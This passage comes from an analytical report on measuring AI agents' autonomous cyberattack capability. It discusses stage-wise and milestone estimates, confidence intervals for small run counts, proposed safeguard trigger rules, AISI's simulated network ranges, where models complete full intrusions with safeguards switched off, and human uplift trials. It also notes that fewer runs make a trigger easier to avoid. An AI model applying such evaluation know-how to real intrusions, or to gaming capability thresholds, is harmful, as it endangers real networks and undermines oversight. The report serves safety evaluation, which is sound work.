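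The scores aren't comparable, so they don't show that choosing what to attack next is the biggest obstacle. A model can disagree with the experts' priorities and still pick a weakness that gets it in, but it can't get in with an exploit that doesn't work.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, points out two more problems. Testing stages separately starts the agent from a prepared, idealised position and cuts off information it would normally carry from one stage to the next. The survey still recommends such tests for pinpointing bottlenecks. They can show which stages an agent is weak at, but a weak stage is a bottleneck only if the attack depends on it.

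### Counting milestones in a full run

If the agent attempts the whole attack, it keeps what it learns along the way. Evaluators can then record how far each run gets, which is much more informative than a list of failures. For example, Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, although it never finished in ten runs.

The average number of steps completed doesn't show where runs get stuck. On a 32-step attack, ten runs that all stop after step 16 have the same average as five perfect runs and five that fail at the first step. In the first case step 17 is probably the bottleneck, but in the second it may be no harder than the other steps.

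Even knowing exactly where an agent stopped doesn't establish why. An agent may get stuck at step 17 because it overlooked a password at step 5, or because it had nearly used up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found that existing AI systems were largely unable to carry out attacks across several machines. That result alone doesn't show whether the systems planned badly or couldn't carry out a good plan.

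Full runs also provide little evidence about late stages. If only two runs in ten reach a stage, evaluators see the agent attempt it twice, both times in runs that had gone unusually well.

### Guided and unguided tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides each of its 40 capture-the-flag tasks into a series of questions called subtasks. In one task, the agent has to identify the file that contains the account credentials, then the file that contains a certain flaw, and finally the hidden string. An agent can be tested in unguided mode, where it gets only the original task, or in subtask mode, where it answers the questions in order.

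This produces three scores: the share of tasks solved without guidance, the share solved with it, and the average share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Solved unguided | Solved with guidance | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

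These scores are out of date, since Anterola and colleagues put the best Cybench result at about 93% by July 2026. But the scores still show that partial credit and final success can diverge. OpenAI o1-preview answered the most questions but solved no more tasks with guidance than without. The differences are also small in absolute terms. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude's drop is one task and Llama's doubling is a gain of three.

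Comparing the two modes comes close to testing for a bottleneck, but the guidance affects every part of the task at once. A question can also give away the answer to the previous one. In the example task, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the flaw, and the next question named that file.

The action limit also differed between the two modes. The agent had 15 actions for an unguided task and five for each question in a guided one. The example has five questions, so guidance allowed 25 actions in total but only five for the last question. A model might therefore do better with guidance because it had more actions overall, or worse because it had fewer at the end.

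### Starting from a later point

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using milestones to estimate success rates that are too low to observe. If an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 1,000 full runs to see one success. Phuong's group started the agent at each milestone with the earlier work already done, then multiplied the success rates from each milestone.

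Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined how well this works. They prove that it gives a steadier estimate than full runs do, as long as the agent can only finish by passing every milestone in order. If p is the true success rate and N is the number of runs, both for the full task and for each milestone, then:

Var(p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂ₙ) ≤ p(1 − p) / N

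The left side is the variance of the milestone estimate, a measure of how much it would fluctuate if evaluators repeated the whole test. The right side is the variance of an estimate from N full runs. The proof uses an approximation that leaves out part of the variance of a product, but the inequality also holds for the exact variance.

Testing from each milestone can make the estimated success rate much more precise. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 30% chance of success, so the agent completes the task 0.81% of the time. There is a 44% chance that 100 full runs all fail. The standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of its typical error, is about 0.9 percentage points with 100 full runs and 0.25 points with 100 runs from each milestone.

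### Why the product was too low

Højmark and colleagues then tried the method on ten tasks involving logic, arithmetic and programming, none of them about cybersecurity. They ran either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 on each full task 100 times, and from each milestone another 100 times.

A full run first counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The estimates were good by this standard, as the observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When any run with the right final answer counted as successful, the observed rate was above the interval for seven of the ten.

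| Task | Milestone estimate | Passed every milestone | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating freon volumes | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Analysing food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Three linked number scripts | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% |

In the freon task, a third of the runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone. The milestone method quite accurately estimated the chance of succeeding by the prescribed route, but its estimate left out runs that succeeded another way. Similarly, a test of one difficult step misses attackers who can go around it.

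Some of the seven gaps are less convincing than others. For the linked scripts, the observed 76% comes from only 100 runs and barely exceeds the interval's upper limit of 75.3%. The gaps for freon and the scavenger hunt are far too large to be due to chance.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose parts depend on each other, which favours the method. They expect a larger bias where an agent has more freedom, such as when debugging a large program. There are often several routes through a cyberattack too, so multiplying stage scores could seriously underestimate an agent's chance of completing the attack.

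A prepared start can also cause the opposite error by making the rest of the task easier, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic experiments. Phuong's group started the agent from a human-written solution, which may be tidier than anything the agent would have produced. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each milestone from the agent's own successful runs. Evaluators who use human-written starts can't assume that the product is too low, because this error may partly offset the other or exceed it.

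### When every run fails

On one of Phuong's tasks, two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs from each of four milestones, for a total of 40 failures per model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts at single milestones a model with 40 failures like these could make before evaluators could no longer say, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

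The limit depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the limit is 185 attempts. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit is 10. An intruder who still has a foothold after a failed attempt to go further is closer to the second case, so a row of zeros is less reassuring than it looks.

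Both figures depend on the assumptions that there is only one route to the goal and that an agent is no more likely to succeed in a real attempt than from the prepared starts, whatever has happened earlier in that attempt. The 40 runs can't confirm either assumption.

### Measuring expert help in bits

Phuong's group had another method for tasks that the agent couldn't complete even with milestones. At each step, the model writes several possible next actions, which are sorted by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help this counts as, measured in bits, the standard unit of information. Choosing the action in position i costs:

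log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

The first action takes 1 bit of help, the second about 2.6 and the fifth about 4.9. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would succeed alone, so the estimate for a task that takes ten bits is about one in 1,000.

Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on all ten of their tasks, usually by a lot. The main reason is that the method counts at least one bit for every step, even when the agent's first choice is correct, so it assumes at best a 50% chance of getting any step right. In the doubling task, the agent only has to submit 1 and keep doubling it. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what it would give for eight correct first choices (1/2⁸).

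A different formula for converting bits into probabilities wouldn't fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until it needs as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates.

The steps where the expert had to look far down the list may still be a clue to where the agent struggles. But the expert can only choose from the model's own suggestions, and may misjudge which will help.

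### Correcting one stage at a time

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o do the five stages in order, passing each result to the next. It completed 31% of 36 attacks. They then replaced its answer at one stage with the experts' answer and looked at the final result.

| Stage with the experts' answer | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Gathering weaknesses | 50% |
| Filtering them | 53% |
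| Choosing what to attack next | 67% |

This is much better evidence about bottlenecks than the separate stage scores. The 67% in the last row probably reflects correcting all three stages, because a correct choice of what to attack also makes up for mistakes in gathering and filtering. If so, correct gathering adds 19 percentage points, correct filtering adds three more (a single run out of 36), and correct choices add another 14, which would make gathering at least as important as choosing.

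The results also show that multiplying stage scores can be misleading. When Yang and colleagues tested exploit writing alone, only 27% of GPT-4o's exploits worked. Yet GPT-4o completed two-thirds of the full attacks when it had the right choices, even though every attack needed at least two actions. The model could revise its exploits during a full attack, and the separate test may have included exploits that the attacks didn't need.

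Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. If an agent failed to identify the flaw in a web application, they told it what the flaw was and let it try to exploit it. In 51 cases, the agent then succeeded. Without the help, all 51 would have looked like failures to exploit a flaw.

Yu and colleagues base their conclusion that agents are much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them on success rates from different setups. The rate of up to 90% for exploiting comes from an agent with an added library of expert knowledge, while the rate of around 50% for finding comes from agents without it. Without the library, the five agents identified between 48% and 58% of the flaws and exploited between 48% and 66%. With it, none of them did better at exploiting than at identifying.

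Those five agents made 250 attempts without the library, identifying the flaw in 134 and exploiting it in 142 (57%). If the 142 include all 51 cases where an agent needed the answer, the agents would have succeeded in only 91 attempts (36%) without that help. If they had received no help but exploited every flaw they identified, they would have succeeded in 54% of attempts, so neither stage is clearly the bottleneck.

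The agents exploited 68% of the flaws they had identified themselves, but only 44% of those they had to be told about. Flaws that are hard to find may also be hard to exploit, or agents may learn something while finding a flaw that helps them exploit it.

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) vary how much help an agent gets, and test attacks on web applications separately from what the agent does after gaining a foothold. For web attacks, the first level of hints reveals which pages have flaws, and the second also reveals the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints. After a foothold, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% with hints that included known flaws and a map of the network.

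Finding the right place to attack therefore seems to be one obstacle, but GPT-5.5 still failed most tasks even with the extra information. Because the two parts are separate, the results don't show how much an improvement in web skills would increase the chance of taking over a whole network.

A test that helps the agent at only one stage can miss a bottleneck if another stage is just as hard. Suppose an attack has two difficult stages, each with a 2% chance of success, and the other stages always succeed. Perfect help with either difficult stage raises the overall success rate from 0.04% to 2%, a fiftyfold increase, but an evaluator who makes ten runs with that help will most likely see ten failures. With perfect help at both stages, every run would succeed, which would reveal the bottlenecks.

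### What ten runs can establish

Full attacks are expensive to run, so evaluators often make only about ten attempts. If an agent succeeds in two of ten, its estimated success rate is 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. By chance, an agent with a true rate of 3% would occasionally succeed at least twice, and one with a true rate of 56% would occasionally succeed no more than twice.

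| Successes in ten runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

On the 32-step simulated attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. Mythos may well be better, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in six. Testing whether help at one stage makes a difference requires the same kind of comparison, so ten runs with help and ten without will reveal only a very large effect.

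The interval also reflects only chance variation between runs on the same network. Ten more runs on that network would narrow it, but they wouldn't show how well the agent would do on a different network.

### A trigger that any success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose that developers apply stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its exact confidence interval is above zero. Evaluators would fix the number of runs, the supporting software and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. The rule is meant to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run.

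A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success rules out zero at any level of confidence. The rule is therefore equivalent to "apply the safeguards if the model ever completes the attack". The lower end of the interval is about 0.25% after one success in ten runs and 0.025% after one in 100.

That rule may be sensible, since one complete attack without human help is worrying. But it makes the number of runs very important. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50, so a developer who wanted to avoid the safeguards would prefer a test with fewer runs.

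The rule would guard against a lucky run only if it required the lower end to be above some positive figure. Anterola and colleagues considered a 5% cut-off for the completion rate but preferred zero, because any other number is harder to defend. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten runs, so Mythos Preview would trigger the safeguards but GPT-5.5 would not.

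A model that doesn't trigger the rule may still be capable. One that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% after ten failures, but ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. It would take 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 5%.

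## Results from complete simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published results from three cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Anterola and colleagues use its 32-step attack in their proposed trigger. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Experts built a chain of weaknesses into both ranges, so AISI knows that a route to the goal exists and can measure how far along it each agent gets.

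Agents start both attacks with access to the network. Nobody is looking for them, and they aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI considers these ranges easier than real networks. The third range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route.

### Steps, tokens and hours

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

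Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. A bigger budget costs money but requires no extra skill from the person using the model. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

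Finishing the attack just by using more tokens would have been expensive, though. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase added another six steps, the model would need several hundred times the 100-million-token budget to average all 32, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per run.

Anterola and colleagues say that the chance of completing the whole attack also rises with the logarithm of the budget. The study can't support that claim, because it found this pattern only for partial progress and none of its runs completed the attack.

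The step counts also make the agents look closer to finishing than they were. In the best run, the agent completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that these made up roughly 6 of the 14 hours (43%) a human expert would need for the whole attack. By that estimate, the completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the other ten about 48 minutes each.

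By April 2026 AISI had raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, without giving a reason or a new estimate for the 22 steps. The best run covered 30% of the expert's work if those steps still take 6 hours, or still 43% if every step takes proportionally longer.

Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. AISI points out that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. An agent with 57% of the expert hours left might have either one or ten difficult steps remaining.

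### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

| Model | Release | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
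| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Every row except the first covers runs with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.5 as failing 15 times, but only five of those runs had the full budget. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%, so the table can't rule out that earlier models would occasionally have finished the attack.

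Mythos Preview's runs varied widely around their average. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. If Mythos Preview had been equally likely to fail at every step, with a 30% chance of completing all 32, its failed runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They ended later than that, which suggests that the middle and later steps were harder than the early ones, although seven runs are too few to show where the difficulty begins.

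AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, but together with the Cooling Tower result it makes a real improvement more likely.

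In the same post, AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in the OpenAI figure that Anterola and colleagues use. They also pair Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps with its six completions, but the average comes from the first version and the completions from the second. The two numbers can't describe one typical set of runs, because the four failures would then have averaged only 7 steps.

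### Is the attack just long?

AISI's shorter tests give some reason to doubt that a 20-hour attack is hard simply because an agent has more chances to make a mistake. They include six self-contained security tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and without that limit it solved the sixth every time.

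If GPT-5.5 succeeds on 95% of ten-hour tasks and fails at a constant rate, it should succeed on about 90% of 20-hour tasks, but it completed The Last Ones only 30% of the time. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them, but the difference is probably too large for task length alone to explain.

The range requires the agent to combine different skills across many machines and to use what it learned earlier. A long task in one place may require much less of this. The April results for Mythos Preview fit this explanation, since it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed the range in only 30% of attempts.

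### Where the agents stalled

AISI marks nine milestones on The Last Ones, ending with full control of the network. In its chart of progress against tokens, which The Decoder reproduced, GPT-4o's progress levels off early. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still climb steeply past a million tokens, and their best runs reach the ninth milestone.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Folkerts and colleagues identified lateral movement (getting from one machine to another) and exfiltration (taking data out) as two bottlenecks on The Last Ones. Both come after the attacker has a foothold, but this finding can't show that getting in is easier, because AISI gave every agent initial access. Liu and colleagues also found that agents struggled with long chains of steps after a foothold, and that the agents' results varied a lot between runs.

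The exfiltration result is awkward for SaferAI, which did not ask how AI would affect this tactic because the tactic seemed reliable enough without AI. But an autonomous agent might get stuck at exfiltration even if a human criminal rarely does. In that case, AI help with exfiltration would matter much less to the criminal than the range results suggest.

Cooling Tower is a clearer example of a misleading failure. AISI built it to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computers. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, as an evaluator who saw only the final score might.

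GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI says such curves can't show whether a model lacks the security skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and keep working over a long attack. Giving GLM-5.2 the result of the step where it stalled and letting it continue would help distinguish these explanations. If it stalled again at the next few steps, planning would be the more likely problem.

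### Cheaper models

AISI tested GLM-5.2 because its weights can be downloaded, and developers can't withdraw a model or enforce safeguards on it once people have the weights. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which can also be downloaded, did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. On AISI's shorter tasks, the two models trailed the best closed ones by only four and five months. AISI considers the results from ranges such as The Last Ones weaker evidence than those from the shorter tasks because it has so few ranges.

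The costs differ much more. A 100-million-token run cost $85 with Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek's failures were mostly bad luck, but would make almost no difference if it always stopped at the same step.

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a working exploit for a flaw it already knows about. That test covers only one part of an attack. AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 once Kimi K3's weights became public,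 which would also measure how far it gets through a network.

### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, models were already doing well on The Last Ones. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

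In AISI's earlier ranges, the agent had to find and follow a planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can discover and exploit a route in a network where nobody planted one. The network's designers had also considered likely threats and followed many standard defensive practices. AISI says that Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones, but can't quantify how much harder.

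AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended one GPT-6 Astra run early.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

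The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to create it. The useful human comparison is the time a skilled team would take to break into the same network.

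According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But it later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The difference between the models is also much smaller on tests of separate skills. The security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of short challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol scored 94% and 85%.

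A gap of that size could compound into a large difference over a full attack. But Zero Energy may also have required something that the short challenges didn't test. AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

Finding an unplanted route may not have been GPT-5.6 Sol's bottleneck, because Zero Energy also has stronger security than The Last Ones. Sol might have failed even if it had known the route. AISI could test this by telling Sol, in general terms, which route an Astra model had found and letting it try again.

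### An accidental head start

A setup error gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from an assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with a foothold, which should show how much of the difficulty is in breaking in.

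Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attacks. AISI therefore can't say whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Those features would have given the models more ways in, but also more to search through.

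These models may well have trouble staying undetected. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, though both scored close to the maximum in simulated network attacks. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, but it was almost no better at evasion. Liu and colleagues likewise found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. A range with no one watching for those signs can't measure how many attacks defenders would stop.

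AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results don't reflect what someone using the public versions could do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on capability. That is fair for this network, since better software around the model or a larger budget could only have made the model faster, but the claim doesn't apply to networks with active defenders.

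### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

According to Thesis9, OpenAI said in August that Astra might reach Critical, its highest level, and then rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity in its system card of 17 November. OpenAI released Astra with tighter safeguards for risky requests and limited the more permissive version to approved security users.

AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating, and points in particular to the part of OpenAI's definition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Because Zero Energy had no planted route, these results are much stronger evidence than success on The Last Ones would have been.

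Because of the setup error, the runs didn't cover the whole attack from outside. Opinions also differ on what counts as a hardened target. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra posed meaningful risks to real systems, but that the abilities it observed didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened ones. AISI's network was well designed but unmonitored, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

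The rating still seems reasonable. OpenAI has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a perfect test, and if it waited for a model to defeat an active security team, it would act too late. But the rating is weaker evidence about which real organisations the model could break into.

### Why stage estimates gave 8% and the range gave 60%

Anterola and colleagues provide an unusual chance to compare the two main ways of estimating an attack's success. Multiplying the estimates for each stage gives 8.4%. Counting complete runs of The Last Ones gives 60% for the newer version of Mythos Preview, about seven times as high.

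Luck could explain some of the difference. With six successes in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 26%, but that would still be three times the stage estimate. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 30% of its runs, about three and a half times the stage estimate.

The two figures also describe different attackers, which is a more basic problem. Anterola and colleagues took the stage estimates from SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and the numbers seem to be those for criminals without AI. Multiplying SaferAI's five main estimates without AI by 85% and 90%, for two of the more reliable tactics, gives 8.4%. SaferAI's most likely values for 2025 AI would give about 10% even with all nine tactics included.

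If that reconstruction is right, part of the gap is the effect of adding AI. Another part arises because SaferAI's attackers have to get into the network, while AISI's agents start inside it. Adjusting the product for these two differences brings it closer to the result on the range.

| Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Seven stages, without AI | 8.4% |
| The same stages, with SaferAI's estimates for near-perfect AI | 17% |
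| The same, starting inside the network | 22% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 60% |

A modest difference at each stage is enough to produce the remaining gap, a factor of about 2.7. A six-stage attack succeeds 22% of the time if each stage succeeds 78% of the time, and 60% of the time if each stage succeeds 92% of the time. Several features of the range could easily account for that difference of 14 percentage points per stage.

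One difference is that AISI put a usable weakness at every point where the agent needed one. SaferAI's estimates cover many companies, some of which won't have the weakness a particular attacker is looking for. AISI's range shows how often an agent can exploit a chain of weaknesses that exists, but real attackers also fail when no such chain exists.

AISI's agents could also try again without getting caught. If an agent had a 78% chance of passing each of the six stages and got one independent retry at each, its overall success rate would be about 74%, so retries alone could more than close the gap. SaferAI's estimates, by contrast, include the chance that defenders catch the attacker during each tactic.

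Another explanation, which Anterola and colleagues emphasise, is that the attacks have different goals and bottlenecks. SaferAI found the largest benefits from AI at initial access and execution, while the agents on The Last Ones had most trouble with lateral movement and exfiltration. These findings measure different things, since the stage where AI helps most needn't be the stage where an agent fails most often.

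This mismatch also can't explain much of the gap. When Anterola and colleagues varied their estimates for the two stages that were hard on the range, the product stayed between about 5% and 12%. Even if both stages always succeeded, the product would be about 15%.

Correlation between stages could matter more, since the experts may have estimated each stage separately. In the most extreme case, any attacker who can do the hardest stage can do all the others, so the whole attack would succeed as often as that stage does. In SaferAI's estimates without AI, the hardest stage is execution, with a 50% chance of success. Complete correlation is unrealistic, but correlation is the only one of these explanations that would make it wrong to multiply the stages' probabilities.

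The most plausible explanation is a combination of AI assistance, starting inside the network, guaranteed weaknesses and retries without penalty. AISI could estimate how much each contributes by removing one at a time and rerunning the same agent. Until someone does this, neither 8.4% nor 60% is a good estimate of how often an AI agent would succeed against a real company.

Anterola and colleagues use the 60% success rate to estimate about $18 billion a year of extra damage from large-scale ransomware and data theft. Their formula makes harm proportional to the success rate, so using 8.4% would reduce the estimate to about $2.5 billion. Both amounts exceed the $1 billion they use for comparison, but the difference would matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

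The same paper also assumes that ransomware attacks on large companies succeed 50% of the time without AI. Anterola and colleagues chose this value to help make their figures add up to a global total for cybercrime. Mythos Preview's 60% would be a small improvement over that baseline but a very large one over 8.4%.

### When every run succeeds

A range that an agent always completes can't show which stage makes it fail. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-6 Astra's interval is almost the same, so these success rates don't distinguish the two models.

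GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 60% less. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives $10 to $11 per hour for both models, so nearly all the saving seems to come from finishing sooner. Times for each stage would show which stages got faster. If GPT-6 Astra spent 30 of its 42.6 hours looking for a route and GPT-6.2 Astra spent five, finding a route would have been the earlier model's bottleneck in time, even though it always found one.

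Evaluators can also make the test harder by reducing the token budget. AISI already limits its self-contained tasks to 2.5 million tokens each. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. On Zero Energy, it could lower the budget until some runs fail and record which stage those runs had reached. This would identify the stages that use the most tokens, which may not be the ones that would stop an attacker with plenty of money.

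Adding active defenders could reveal bottlenecks that don't appear on an undefended network. For example, if GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 50% when a security team began watching, and the team caught most of the failed runs during lateral movement, then lateral movement would be a bottleneck only on the defended network.

The planned outside start could be especially informative because the agent does so well from inside. If it almost always finishes once it has a foothold, its success rate from outside almost directly measures how often it gets in. A 40% success rate, for example, would mean that nearly all the failures happened at initial access. This assumes that a foothold the agent gains itself is as useful as the one AISI provides, which AISI could check by recording how often the agent finishes after getting in on its own.

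## Evidence from human trials and real intrusions

AISI's ranges measure what an agent can do alone. Uplift studies compare people with and without AI to test whether AI helps a human attacker get further.

### What an uplift trial has to compare

Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled. Both groups should get the same task, the same time and the same ordinary tools, including search engines, since real attackers have those. Researchers also need to record how many people finish the whole attack and where the others stop. Otherwise they can't tell whether AI relieved a bottleneck or only helped with steps that people were already getting through.

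Comparisons without random assignment can be hard to interpret. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams did worse with it. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so the elite teams that used it may have been stronger anyway.

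### Trials with chatbots

An early study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each had an hour to attempt a simulated attack without an AI model, then an hour to attempt a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many of four stages each person completed: reconnaissance, identifying a weakness, exploiting it and gaining wider permissions.

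With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more stages and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole attack in either hour. Everyone used the model second, so practice in the first hour could also explain any improvement. Some volunteers were also short of time in the second hour because of meetings. If half of the volunteers had used the model first, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of practice.

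The UK's AISI later commissioned a larger, randomised trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three complete attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026.

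Most differences in completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. An 18-point gain would matter in practice, but a trial of this size can easily fail to detect it. If each group had contained 40 novices, for example, the margin of error would have been roughly 20 points either way.

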